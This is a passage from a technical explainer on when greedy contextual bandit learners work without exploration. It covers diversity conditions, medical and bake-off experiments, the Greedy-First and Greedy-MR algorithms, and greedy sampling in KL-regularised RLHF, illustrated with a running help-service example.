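$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb E[\phi^\star(x)\phi^\star(x)^\top]\big)>0.$$

In a variant of one of their two-dimensional examples, the help service describes each reply by how much illustration and written detail it has, and the true weights are (1, 1). Half of its users are novices and half are experts.

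| User | Best reply | Other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Illustrated guide (2, 0), worth 2 | Short note (0, 1), worth 1 |
| Expert | Full article (0, 2), worth 2 | Short note (0, 1), worth 1 |

The best replies, (2, 0) and (0, 2), span the plane, so HLS holds. An upper-confidence-bound learner makes few mistakes, so it mostly sends guides to novices and articles to experts. These replies keep improving its estimates of both weights, so the uncertainty bonuses shrink. Once the bonuses are too small to make up the difference of 1 between the two replies, the learner makes no more mistakes and its regret stops growing.

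A greedy learner can fail on the same problem. Suppose one unlucky rating of a guide leaves the weight of illustration at 0.2. The service then predicts 0.4 for a guide and about 1 for a note, so it sends notes to novices and articles to experts. Neither contains any illustration, so the estimate stays at 0.2 and the service loses 0.5 per round on average for ever. The best replies would have corrected the error, but the service does not send guides. (In the original example the inferior reply is (1/2, 1/2), and a greedy learner would not get stuck, because ratings of that reply depend on both weights.)

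A company can therefore use HLS to determine when exploration can end, but not to justify skipping it. Papini and colleagues prove that neither HLS nor covariate diversity, adapted to shared weights, implies the other. Their constant-regret bound also requires a minimum gap between the best action and the rest in every context, and the constant is large. For the novices and experts, with rating noise of variance 1 and 98 per cent confidence, their formula guarantees no further mistakes only after about 350 million rounds.

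Whether HLS holds depends partly on which features engineers choose, because the same rewards can be linear in several different sets of features. Papini and colleagues give an algorithm that does nearly as well as it would with the best set on a list. *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that learns the features themselves and uses a statistical test to avoid exploring too much. *Breaking the √T Barrier* (Ghosh and Sankararaman, 2022) assumes that each action's contexts are independent, average zero and vary in every direction. It obtains polylogarithmic regret without requiring a minimum gap, but its algorithm also explores.

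| Condition | Model | Who explores | Regret as $T$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate diversity and a margin condition (Bastani and colleagues) | Separate weights, two actions | Nobody | $\log T$ |
| Normal disturbances (Kannan and colleagues) | Shared weights | Nobody | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms |
| Local Anti-Concentration (Kim and Oh) | Shared weights | Nobody | Power of $\log T$ |
| One independent, varied action that is always possible (Ichikawa and colleagues) | Shared weights, few of which matter | Nobody | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms |
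| Compatibility for the best actions and a margin condition (Lee and colleagues) | Shared weights, few of which matter | The learner, in random trials at the start | Power of $\log T$ |
| Independent contexts with mean zero (Ghosh and Sankararaman) | Shared weights | The learner, through optimism | Power of $\log T$ |
| HLS and a minimum gap (Hao and colleagues; Papini and colleagues) | Shared weights | The learner, until bonuses no longer matter | Constant |

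### Ordinary features that cause trouble

Every condition in the table makes the contexts of the actions *taken* vary in every direction that matters for later choices. For a greedy learner, they must vary this way even when its estimates are wrong. All the results also assume that a weighted sum of features determines the rewards. Hao and colleagues call the assumptions behind the early greedy results "brittle", and three common kinds of feature show why.

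A constant feature violates Local Anti-Concentration because it has no density, Ghosh and Sankararaman's condition because its average is not zero, and relaxed symmetry because its mirror image never occurs. It also violates covariate diversity. HLS can still hold with a constant feature, since best actions at (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the plane.

Rare categories can satisfy a condition in theory but provide almost no variation. If one user in 10,000 has an enterprise licence, a 0-or-1 feature for that licence has a mean square of 0.0001, and the choice of actions can't raise it because the feature describes the user. Asymptotic theory may not show this problem. Hao and colleagues note that the constant in their lower bound does not depend on how often each context occurs, so it may be a poor guide to what happens over a realistic number of rounds.

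The guarantees still hold when features nearly always move together, but they are weaker. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, the function $\mathcal L$ is 100 times as steep as for independent ones. Kim and Oh's guaranteed variation is inversely proportional to the square of $\mathcal L$, so it is 10,000 times smaller, although the actual variation in the weakest direction (before selection) is only 100 times smaller.

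Perfect correlation between two features is dangerous when it holds for the actions the learner takes but not for every available action. If it holds for all of them, the learner never needs to tell the features apart. Suppose that reading time has equalled detail in every reply the service has sent. The true weights are 0.5 for detail and −0.3 for reading time, but the service can learn only their sum, 0.2, from the ratings, and it settles on 0.1 for each. An editor then adds a concise reply with detail 0.9 and reading time 0.2. Its true value is 0.39, but the service predicts 0.11 and keeps sending a long reply at (0.9, 0.9), for which it correctly predicts 0.18.

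## How has the greedy algorithm done in experiments?

Because the bounds in the theorems are so loose, the practical case for greedy learning rests mostly on experiments. The greedy algorithm has generally done well in them, but most measure a learner's average result over everyone, which can be good even when the learner always treats a small group of people wrongly.

### Simulations with and without an intercept

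Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 problems with two actions, three features and 10,000 rounds each. They compared the greedy algorithm with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, two versions of Thompson sampling, and Goldenshluger and Zeevi's algorithm, which makes scheduled trials. When the contexts satisfied covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm had clearly lower regret than all of these, including the version of Thompson sampling that started from the correct prior. When they added an intercept to the same contexts, the greedy algorithm's average regret grew linearly.

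That average combines two very different outcomes, because the greedy learner did well on a large share of the problems and locked in on others. (Greedy-First, which explores only if greedy learning appears to be failing, switched to exploring in 69 of the 1,000 problems in one version of this test and 139 in another.)

The greedy algorithm's lead may come partly from its competitors exploring too much. In a smaller test with yes-or-no rewards, it did far better than an upper-confidence-bound algorithm designed for such rewards. Bastani and colleagues suspect that the competitor's uncertainty bonuses were too large, because they grow exponentially with the size of the contexts and weights. This result supports exploring less than that algorithm does, but it doesn't show that exploring is useless. In further simulations, the greedy algorithm did better with more features and worse with more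 actions.

### Four medical datasets

Bastani and colleagues also used real patient data. Each dataset records the correct class for every patient, such as a diagnosis or a dose range. The learner receives the patient's features, picks a class, and gets a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. They averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the patients.

| Dataset | Features | Actions | Result for the greedy algorithm |
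|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 14 | 2 | Lowest regret, level with Greedy-First |
| Eye movement | 27 | 3 | Lowest regret, level with Greedy-First |
| Cardiotocography (fetal monitoring) | 35 | 3 | Got stuck, and did worse than learners that explored |
| Warfarin dosing | 93 | 3 | Lowest regret, but no patient ever got the high dose |

The cardiotocography result may depend on details of the set-up. Luo and Bayati report in *Geometry-Aware Approaches for Balancing Performance and Theoretical Guarantees in Linear Bandits* that greedy learning did well on a dataset of the same name and on two others. They used regularised least squares and added random noise to the rewards, either of which could have helped the learner avoid getting stuck. In their simulations, greedy learning did well when each round offered 100 new random actions that shared one set of weights, but poorly when there were ten actions,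 each with its own weights.

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies a lot between patients. Very few patients in the dataset needed the high dose, so a learner could score better by never giving the high dose than by finding out who needed it. For example, if 50 of 5,000 patients need it, a learner that never gives it but is otherwise perfect makes 50 mistakes. A learner that tries it on 100 random patients makes about 99 mistakes in those trials, so it scores worse even if it treats everyone else correctly. It would need about 9,900 patients to catch up.

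But the first learner makes its 50 mistakes on the patients who need the high dose, and it gets all of them wrong. More data would not help these patients, because a learner that never gives the high dose collects no data on its effects. Bastani and colleagues point out that the exploring algorithms would have overtaken the greedy one if there had been more patients, and that the greedy one would have performed poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients had counted for more than other mistakes. A hospital that looked only at the regret curve would have picked the algorithm that gives every high-dose patient the wrong dose.

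### The bake-off

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems in the same way. They used 200 of them to choose each algorithm's settings and compared the algorithms on 324 others. One algorithm beats another on a dataset if its error rate is significantly lower at the 5 per cent level.

The table gives the number of datasets on which greedy learning was significantly better and significantly worse than four exploring methods. It has two columns because the results depend on how the losses are coded.

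| Exploring method | How it explores | Right = −1, wrong = 0: greedy better / worse | Right = 0, wrong = 1: greedy better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB, optimistic version | Takes the action with the lowest plausible loss | 8 / 16 | 5 / 69 |
| Cover-NU | Spreads its choices over several policies trained to differ | 41 / 33 | 36 / 51 |
| Greedy bagging | Trains several policies on random resamples of the data | 65 / 16 | 72 / 39 |
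| Epsilon-greedy | Takes a random action 2 per cent of the time | 59 / 6 | 69 / 21 |

Under the first coding, greedy learning came a close second to RegCB overall. Its 8 wins and 16 losses against RegCB are close to a draw, since two equally good methods tested on independent data would each win about 16 of 324 comparisons by chance. Under the second coding, it clearly lost to RegCB. Most datasets showed no significant difference between greedy learning and any method in the table. These results are much more mixed than the summary by Bastani and colleagues, who cite the bake-off as finding that the greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of others on more than 400 datasets.

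The coding matters partly because every estimate starts at 0. In the first coding, 0 is the loss for a wrong answer, so an untried action looks bad, while in the second, 0 is the loss for a right answer, so an untried action looks good and the learner is likely to try it. The first coding gave the greedy learner a significantly lower error rate on 136 datasets and a higher one on only 42, even though the second should help it by encouraging it to try new actions. Bietti and colleagues suggest that learners are usually wrong at first, so the loss for a wrong answer is the better initial estimate. This seemingly minor programming choice can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of whether to explore.

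"A Contextual Bandit Bake-off" gives the diversity of contexts as a possible reason for the greedy algorithm's success, along with noise from the training procedure and random tie-breaking. Its comparison does not separate these explanations. The results do give some indirect support to the theory about diverse contexts, which is strongest for two actions. About three-quarters of the datasets in the collection have only two classes. On all held-out datasets under the first coding, greedy learning had 10 more significant wins than losses against Cover-NU. On the 89 with three or more classes, it had 6 more losses than wins.

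Classification datasets may also be unusually easy for greedy learners. Every class in such a dataset is the right answer for some cases, whereas a real service can include actions that are right for no one. Bietti and colleagues also shuffled the data, so early and late cases came from the same distribution, and they call this lack of change a key limitation of their study. Every mistake on these 324 datasets carries the same one-point penalty, so the scores don't separate harmless errors from disastrous ones.

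The bake-off also could not have detected the warfarin problem on most of its datasets, because about 70 per cent of them have at most 1,000 cases. With 500 cases and error rates around 20 per cent, one method must beat another by about 4 percentage points for the difference to count as significant. Even with 10,000 cases, the threshold is about 0.9 points. A learner that is always wrong about a group making up 1 per cent of cases adds at most 1 point to its error rate.

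A company that never explores may also find it hard to check later whether another policy would have served its users better, a drawback that greedy learning's error rate does not show. Bietti and colleagues tested whether each algorithm's records could be used to estimate how well a different policy would have done. Epsilon-greedy's records gave good estimates because they include some random actions, while the greedy algorithm's records gave poor ones.

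### When there are very many actions

A greedy learner can also do well without any contexts if it has enough actions. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, studied problems with $K \ge \sqrt T$ actions. Their greedy algorithm, which first tries every action once, did extremely well in 400 simulated runs. A version that uses only a random subset of the actions beat every other algorithm they tested, including upper-confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling.

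Suppose the help service has a large library of stock replies, whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call a reply *reliable* if its true success rate is at least 95 per cent and its running average would never fall to 90 per cent or below, however often the service sent it. A random reply has a 3.75 per cent chance of being reliable:

$$\int_{0.95}^{1}(10\mu-9)\,d\mu=0.0375.$$

Here $10\mu-9$ is the probability that the running average of a reply with success rate $\mu$ stays above 90 per cent for ever. If the library contains at least one reliable reply, the service cannot settle on a reply with a true success rate below 90 per cent, because that reply's average would eventually drop below the reliable one's and the service would switch. The chance that the library contains no reliable reply is about 93 per cent with two replies and about 2 per cent with 100.

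For yes-or-no rewards, Bayati and colleagues prove that greedy regret is at most of order $\max(K,\,T/K)$, up to logarithmic factors. With constants set to 1 and a million rounds, this is 100,000 for 10 actions but only 1,000 for 1,000 actions, which matches the best possible order, $\sqrt T$. For more general rewards, the bound is of order $\max(K,\,T/\sqrt K)$, which is smallest at 10,000 actions, where it equals 10,000. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) proves near-optimal worst-case bounds for greedy learning on a random subset of actions, including in problems with infinitely many actions or a continuous range of actions. It also finds that the theoretical disadvantage of greedy learning is smaller over shorter runs.

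Bayati and colleagues stress that this free exploration differs from the kind that varied contexts provide. Varied contexts bring a neglected action back into use, so the learner can correct its estimate. With many actions, the learner may permanently abandon a good action after one bad result, and it does well only because other actions are nearly as good. Having many actions therefore doesn't help when one action has no good substitute, as with the high dose of warfarin. The method also begins by trying every action on somebody. With a thousand replies, the first thousand users each get an untested reply, so a company that wants to avoid experimenting on its users gains little from the method.

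### Logged data and live traffic

Greedy learning also does well in tests on the logs of real recommender systems, but partly because of how those tests work. Pires, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploitation Over Exploration*, found that a greedy linear model matched or beat its exploring counterparts on 89 per cent of their datasets. When they tuned the exploring models, the best settings were usually those with the least exploration. They attribute these results to a flaw in the test. The log contains only what users did with the items they saw at the time, so a model that recommends something else often has no recorded outcome to learn from. It then loses reward by exploring without gaining information. The bake-off avoids this bias because the experimenters know the right answer for every case, so they can work out the reward of any action.

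Li and colleagues built a simulator to avoid the problem of missing outcomes. They fitted a model to about 200,000 decisions from a 2025 email marketing campaign, with 113 features per customer and 50 possible offers, and used it to generate customers' responses. When the model stayed fixed, all the methods performed about the same, and a purely greedy one was sometimes the best early on. In a simpler version with two customer features and 18 offers, pure greedy learning did poorly. Both results fit the idea that varied contexts replace exploration. However, every run began with 1,000 random decisions, or about 20 per offer in the full version, so even the greedy learner started with some exploratory data.

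The greedy method that Li and colleagues recommend is partly random. It trains its model in steps and stops when further steps no longer improve predictions on a randomly chosen part of the data. A different random split can change when training stops, and therefore which action looks best. For two actions without contexts, they show that the chance of taking the worse-looking action is close to that under Thompson sampling. For example, if two replies had each been tried 100 times, with success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, a user would get the worse-looking reply about 8 per cent of the time. A company that had given up exploration for ethical reasons might still be running random trials on its users without realising it.

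When the simulated customers' preferences changed, this method adapted faster than a greedy learner without early stopping, and adding deliberate exploration brought little or no benefit. The accidental randomness may have had the same effect as exploration, so the result is weak evidence for avoiding exploratory actions altogether.

A live test avoids both the gaps in logged data and the assumptions of a simulator. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes one that lasted almost two weeks on a busy shopping site. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm ordered the rows of products on a page for half of the users, while the other half saw a fixed order. The algorithm got more clicks, but the test had no greedy group, so the results don't show whether a greedy algorithm would have done just as well without the uncertainty bonus.

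## Can a learner tell from its own data that it needs to explore?

Greedy learning works on some problems but gets stuck on a worse action in others, and a company usually can't tell beforehand which kind it has. Bastani and colleagues designed Greedy-First to check this during use. The algorithm starts out greedy, keeps checking how varied its data on each action are, and begins to explore only if the data on some action are too uniform.

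### How Greedy-First works

The company chooses a waiting period $t_0$ and a required amount of variation $\lambda_0$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Act greedily for $t_0$ rounds.
2. After each later round $t$, compute the data matrix $\hat\Sigma_i = X^\top X$ for every action $i$, where the rows of $X$ are the contexts in which the learner took that action.
3. Find the minimum eigenvalue of each matrix, which measures variation in the direction in which those contexts vary least.
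4. If any minimum eigenvalue is below $\lambda_0 t/4$, switch for good to an algorithm that explores. Otherwise stay greedy.

Bastani and colleagues switch to an extension of Goldenshluger and Zeevi's algorithm, which gives each action to a few users regardless of their contexts, at intervals that double. With two actions and one trial of each at a time, each action gets 13 of these trials in 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound algorithm would also work.

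Take the help service whose context is $(1, z)$, where $z$ is the user's experience. It underrates walk-throughs so badly that it sends everyone short replies, at a cost of 0.245 points per round. Suppose eight users received a walk-through before the service locked in. With $t_0 = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.02$, each minimum eigenvalue must be at least 5.0 in round 1,001. The data matrices are

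$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{short}}=\begin{pmatrix}993&-1\\-1&331\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma_{\text{walk-through}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

where the diagonal holds the number of ratings and the sum of $z^2$, and the other entries hold the sum of $z$. The minimum eigenvalues are 331 and 2.8. Short replies pass, walk-throughs fail, and the service starts to explore after losing about 245 points.

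Counting ratings would not be enough. If 300 walk-throughs had all gone to users with $z$ above 0.8, the minimum eigenvalue would be only about 0.55, which is lower than it would be with eight ratings from varied users.

### Why the guarantee holds

Greedy-First has regret of at most $C\log T + 2t_0x_{\max}b_{\max}$, whether or not covariate diversity holds. The proof for the greedy algorithm uses diversity only to show that the minimum eigenvalues stay above $\lambda_0t/4$, and Greedy-First checks this directly. While the test passes, the rest of the proof applies for any number of actions. After Greedy-First switches to the exploring algorithm, that algorithm's logarithmic guarantee applies.

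Greedy-First still needs the other assumptions, including independent contexts, a correct linear model and a margin condition. Each action must also be either clearly best for some varied group of users or, for every user, clearly worse than that user's best action.

With two actions and covariate diversity, the probability that Greedy-First ever switches is at most

$$\frac{80\,d\,x_{\max}^2}{\lambda_0}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda_0t_0}{40\,x_{\max}^2}\Big).$$

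For users spread evenly over the disk, this falls below 1 per cent at a waiting period of about 3,800 rounds. A much shorter period would usually be enough, because variation in this case grows four times as fast as the test requires. Bastani and colleagues advise making $t_0$ much larger than the number of actions times the number of features, and found in simulations that the exact value mattered little.

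### Setting the threshold

If $\lambda_0$ is too high, even a service that has learned the best policy can fail the test. In the example, the best policy sends short replies only to the 30 per cent of users with $z$ below −0.4. These users are so alike that the minimum eigenvalue for short replies grows by only 0.006 per round, just above the 0.005 per round required with $\lambda_0 = 0.02$. With $\lambda_0 = 0.05$, the service would fail and start running trials on its users, although it already made the right choice for all of them. If $\lambda_0$ is too low, the test detects lock-in late. With $\lambda_0 = 0.001$, the locked-in service would pass until about round 11,200.

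Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating the threshold from the waiting period:

$$\hat\lambda_0=\frac{1}{2t_0}\min_i\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma_{i,t_0}).$$

If the estimate is zero, the learner switches at once. Otherwise the requirement at $t_0$ is one-eighth of the weakest action's eigenvalue, then rises in proportion to $t$. This rule is weak because it sets its standard from data that may already be bad. An action that stops receiving ratings before $t_0$ doesn't fail the test until around $8t_0$, so the locked-in service would continue until round 8,000 and lose another 1,700 points.

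### How often it switched

In the simulations with two actions, Greedy-First never switched in 1,000 runs when covariate diversity held, whichever of two distributions the true weights came from. With an intercept, it switched 69 times when the weights were centred on zero and 139 times when each action's weights were centred at random on either 1 or −1. The higher number is probably due to the intercepts, which often differ by about 2 under the second distribution, making one action the best for nearly everybody. Greedy-First had the lowest average regret in both settings, because it avoided trials in most runs and recovered in those where greedy learning failed.

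The test also detected the neglected high dose in the warfarin data, so Greedy-First switched to exploring. It then did worse than greedy learning over the available patients.

### What passing and failing mean

Greedy-First will eventually switch if some action is worse for everyone. Suppose an action's reward is always at least $h$ below that of the best action. A learner with logarithmic regret can then take that action only about $(\log T)/h$ times, so the variation in the action's data grows no faster than that. The test requires this variation to grow at a steady rate.

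Bastani and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, since the operator can decide whether to drop the action or explore it. But the test does little to help the operator choose, because a useless action and an underrated one both fail it. In the example, the service's estimates put walk-throughs below short replies for every user. An operator who trusted those estimates would drop walk-throughs and make the mistake permanent. But if the action really is harmful to everyone, scheduled trials would still give it to users, regardless of who they are.

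Passing the test does not prove success either, because the test measures how much the contexts vary, not whether the model is right. Suppose the service models the value of each reply as a multiple of $z$, with no intercept. Short replies are worth $0.5z$ and walk-throughs $-0.5z$, except that a walk-through is worth 1 to users with $z$ above 0.9. The service sends walk-throughs only to users with $z$ below 0, where its model fits perfectly. Both replies will always pass the test by a factor of four, yet one user in 20 gets the wrong reply and loses about 0.5.

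The data matrix also keeps all past data, so the test can keep passing long after the service stops sending a reply. On the disk, each reply's matrix has a minimum eigenvalue of about 12,500 after 100,000 rounds. If the service then stopped sending walk-throughs, the test would not fail until round 400,000. Old data are good enough if nothing has changed, but they cannot show how walk-throughs would do with a kind of user who has not arrived yet.

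### Correcting only the uncertainty that matters

Greedy-First requires variation in every direction, including directions that could not affect any choice. Luo and Bayati instead compare uncertainty about the action taken with uncertainty about the action that might be best. They use the shared-parameter model, which can also represent separate weights.

Let $V_t$ be the data matrix plus a small multiple of the identity. The uncertainty about an action $x$ is then $w_t(x)=\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$. With high probability, the error in its predicted reward is at most $\beta\,w_t(x)$, where $\beta$ grows slowly with the number of rounds. A greedy learner takes $\tilde x_t$ because its predicted reward is at least as high as that of the truly best action $x_t^*$. The loss in that round can therefore be no more than the two prediction errors together:

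$$\text{loss}_t\le\beta\big(w_t(x_t^*)+w_t(\tilde x_t)\big)=\beta\,(1+\alpha_t)\,w_t(\tilde x_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{w_t(x_t^*)}{w_t(\tilde x_t)}.$$

Taking an action reduces the uncertainty about it, so the squared uncertainties of the actions taken, $w_t(\tilde x_t)^2$, add up to only about $d\log T$. The corresponding sum for the best action has no such limit if the learner neglects that action, which is how greedy learning gets stuck on a worse one. But if the *uncertainty ratio* $\alpha_t$ stays bounded, regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

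The learner does not know which action is best, but it can calculate an upper limit on the ratio. Luo and Bayati explain that with a short list of actions, the learner computes a confidence interval for each, rules out any action whose interval lies entirely below another's, and finds the widest interval among the rest. With a continuous range of actions, it uses a formula based on the eigenvalues of $V_t$.

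The corrected algorithm, Greedy-MR, checks in each round whether the upper limit $1+\alpha_t$ exceeds a threshold $\mu$. If it does, Greedy-MR takes the action that an upper-confidence-bound algorithm would take. Otherwise it acts greedily. Unlike Greedy-First, it can return to acting greedily in the next round.

Suppose the service predicts 0.4 for its best text reply, give or take 0.1, and −1 for a video, give or take 2. The video could be worth as much as 1, so the service cannot rule it out. The ratio of the two margins is 20, so with $\mu = 8$ the service sends the video. If the margin for the video were only 0.5, its value could be −0.5 at most, and the service would rule it out and stay greedy, however few ratings of videos it had. Greedy-MR can therefore avoid a clearly bad action, which Greedy-First cannot. But when Greedy-MR explores, it uses only the top of the interval, so in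 the first case it sends the video even though the video could be worth as little as −3.

The regret of Greedy-MR is at most of order $\max\{\mu,2\}\,d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows faster with $T$ than Greedy-First's logarithmic bound, but it requires neither a margin condition nor contexts from a fixed distribution. It does require a correct linear model and known limits on the noise and the size of the weights.

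Luo and Bayati averaged 100 runs of each experiment. With ten actions that each had their own weights, Greedy-MR beat both the plain greedy algorithm and the upper-confidence-bound algorithm. In a 30-dimensional problem where one available action never gave any reward or information, the greedy algorithm had linear regret, while Greedy-MR had sublinear regret. On three classification datasets where greedy learning already did well, the correction preserved its performance. Most corrections came early, so a small amount of exploration was enough, but nearly all of it fell on the first users.

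### Confidence intervals from greedy data

An operator deciding whether to drop a neglected action would want a confidence interval for its value. The textbook interval can mislead, because a greedy learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) explains that this kind of feedback often invalidates standard methods, but that valid inference is possible if the rule for choosing actions is *stable*, which roughly means that the data matrix grows in much the same way in every run. A greedy learner that locks in during some runs and succeeds in others is not stable.

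The intervals Luo and Bayati use are valid for any way of choosing actions, including greedy choice, but they are wide. With two features, 1,000 rounds and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives an interval about 2.3 times as wide as the textbook one, before adding an allowance for the size of the weights. With 50 features, it is nearly ten times as wide.

These intervals also depend on the linear model being correct. If it may be wrong, the usual remedy requires random actions. Chen, Lu and Song studied an epsilon-greedy learner in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* (2020). They weighted each result by the inverse of the probability of the action taken, so a result from an action that had a 1 per cent chance counts 100 times. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) lets the probabilities shrink over time but still assumes that every action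 has a minimum probability in each round. A purely greedy learner gives every action except the best-looking one a probability of zero, so reweighting cannot make up for the missing results.

A few random actions would show that the model is wrong for users with $z$ above 0.9. If the service sent 1 per cent of users the worse-looking reply, it would collect about four ratings of walk-throughs from this group in 8,000 rounds. Those ratings would average about 1, but the model predicts about −0.5. The 80 users in the trial would lose about 34 points in total, whereas users lose about 210 points over the same period if the error goes undetected.

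## What is proved for language models and for agents that act over many steps?

Language models usually pick their replies at random, so a service built on one already collects some of the data that a strictly greedy learner would miss. Since 2025, several papers have proved that learning works for such models under a policy they call "greedy", although that policy keeps sending replies it does not rate highest.

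### Learning from comparisons

Suppose the help service writes its replies with a language model and asks users to choose between two of them. The user's prompt is the context, each reply is an action, and the user's choice is the feedback. Developers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

The most common model of such choices, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives each reply $a$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $R(x,a)$. A user then prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability

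$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,a)-R(x,b))}}.$$

If two replies have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the user picks the better one 52.5 per cent of the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the user picks a reply with reward 1 over a reply with reward 0 only 73 per cent of the time, so the service needs many comparisons.

The learner also pays a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_0$, typically the language model as it was before it learned from preferences. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

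$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,a)-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models, and a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. The solution is

$$\pi_R(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reply's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^\eta$. A reply that the reference model can write therefore never disappears, and one that it cannot write never appears.

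The penalty also speeds up learning. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) was the first to prove that a learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised policy with a number of samples that grows like $1/\varepsilon$, where ordinary bandit problems need about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Small errors in the learner's reward estimates cause only small errors in its probabilities, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the error.

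### What "greedy" means here

The algorithm that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, call greedy works like this:

1. A prompt arrives. Draw one reply from the current policy and a second from the reference model.
2. Ask the user which reply is better.
3. From a list of candidate reward functions, pick the one that makes all the comparisons so far most likely.
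4. Compute the best penalised policy for that reward function, as if it were exactly right, and use it in the next round.

It is greedy in that step 4 adds no bonus for uncertainty, but the policy is still random. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, states that "greedy" here does not mean selecting replies deterministically.

The example where the help service locked in on walk-throughs shows the difference most clearly. The true success rates are 60 per cent for short replies and 50 per cent for walk-throughs, but the service's estimates are 0 and about 0.5. Suppose the service now uses the penalised policy, with a reference model that writes each kind of reply half of the time. Each user gets one reply and reports whether it worked, as in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026). The probability of a short reply is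 then $1/(1+e^{0.5\eta})$.

| η | Users who get a short reply while the service underrates it | Users who get a walk-through once the service knows the true rates | Factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 48% | 7 |
| 4 | 12% | 40% | 12,000 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 27% | 4.9 billion |
| 20 | 0.005% | 12% | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |

With $\eta=1$, more than a third of users get the reply that looks worse, and their results soon correct the estimate. The policy has far more randomness than the 2 per cent in the bake-off's epsilon-greedy algorithm. It sends these replies to stay close to the reference model, not to gain information, but a user who gets one is in the same position as a user in a randomised trial. A company that uses this method can truthfully say that it has added no exploration, even though it doesn't always give users the reply it thinks best.

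### Why random replies are enough

Wang and colleagues' proof shows exactly where the randomness does its work:

1. The loss in one round is at most $\eta$ times the average squared error of the estimated rewards, where the average is over replies from a policy of the penalised form.
2. The estimates fit past data well. Added up over all past rounds, their expected squared error on the replies the service sent is at most of order $\log(NT/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure.
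3. Any two penalised policies give the same reply probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. Estimates that are accurate on past replies must therefore be fairly accurate on today's replies too.
4. So the loss in round $t$ is at most of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log(NT/\delta)/t$, and adding up over $T$ rounds gives regret of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)$.

In Bastani and colleagues' theorem, covariate diversity served the purpose of step 3, because varied users kept every action in use. In the greedy RLHF theorem, the random replies do this instead, and the result would hold even if every user sent the same prompt. The success of greedy RLHF is therefore not evidence that varied contexts can replace exploratory actions.

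Wu and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret for comparisons, including a more general model in which users may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their stated bound has a factor of $e^\eta$ and another for the complexity of the candidate list. Wang and colleagues traced the constants through the general model's proof and found a factor of $\eta e^{3\eta}+\eta^3e^{9\eta}$, which is about 8,100 at $\eta=1$. Their own proof reduces this to $\eta e^\eta$, or about 2.7.

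No proof can remove the basic trade-off, though. As $\eta$ grows, the service acts more on what it has learned and explores less. Wang and colleagues simulated a small problem with three contexts and three actions at values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than an upper-confidence-bound algorithm when the penalty was strong, but fell behind when it was weak, because it could stay concentrated on inferior actions. (In Wu and colleagues' simulations with comparisons, greedy sampling was already slightly worse at $\eta=1$, though its regret grew at a similar rate.)

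### Regret that leaves out the random replies

These regret bounds compare the learner with the best *penalised* policy, which is randomised. At $\eta=1$, that policy sends walk-throughs to 48 per cent of users even when the true success rates are known. This leaves about 47,500 more problems unsolved per million users than always sending short replies would, but it adds nothing to the penalised regret. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the second reply in each comparison comes from the reference model and does not count towards regret either.

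Kang uses a different measure, *temperature-zero regret*, which counts only what users would lose if they got the reply with the highest learned reward. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Kang proves that the total regret stays below a fixed bound however long the learner runs, if the best reply to each prompt beats every other reply by some minimum gap. The learner then only has to estimate rewards accurately enough to identify the best reply, and the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the amount of data.

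Temperature-zero regret is a sensible measure for a company that trains a model on paid raters and then releases it with the randomness switched off. It is a poor measure of what happens to people who use the system while it learns, because it doesn't count the random replies they receive. The proof would not apply if the company also switched off the randomness during learning.

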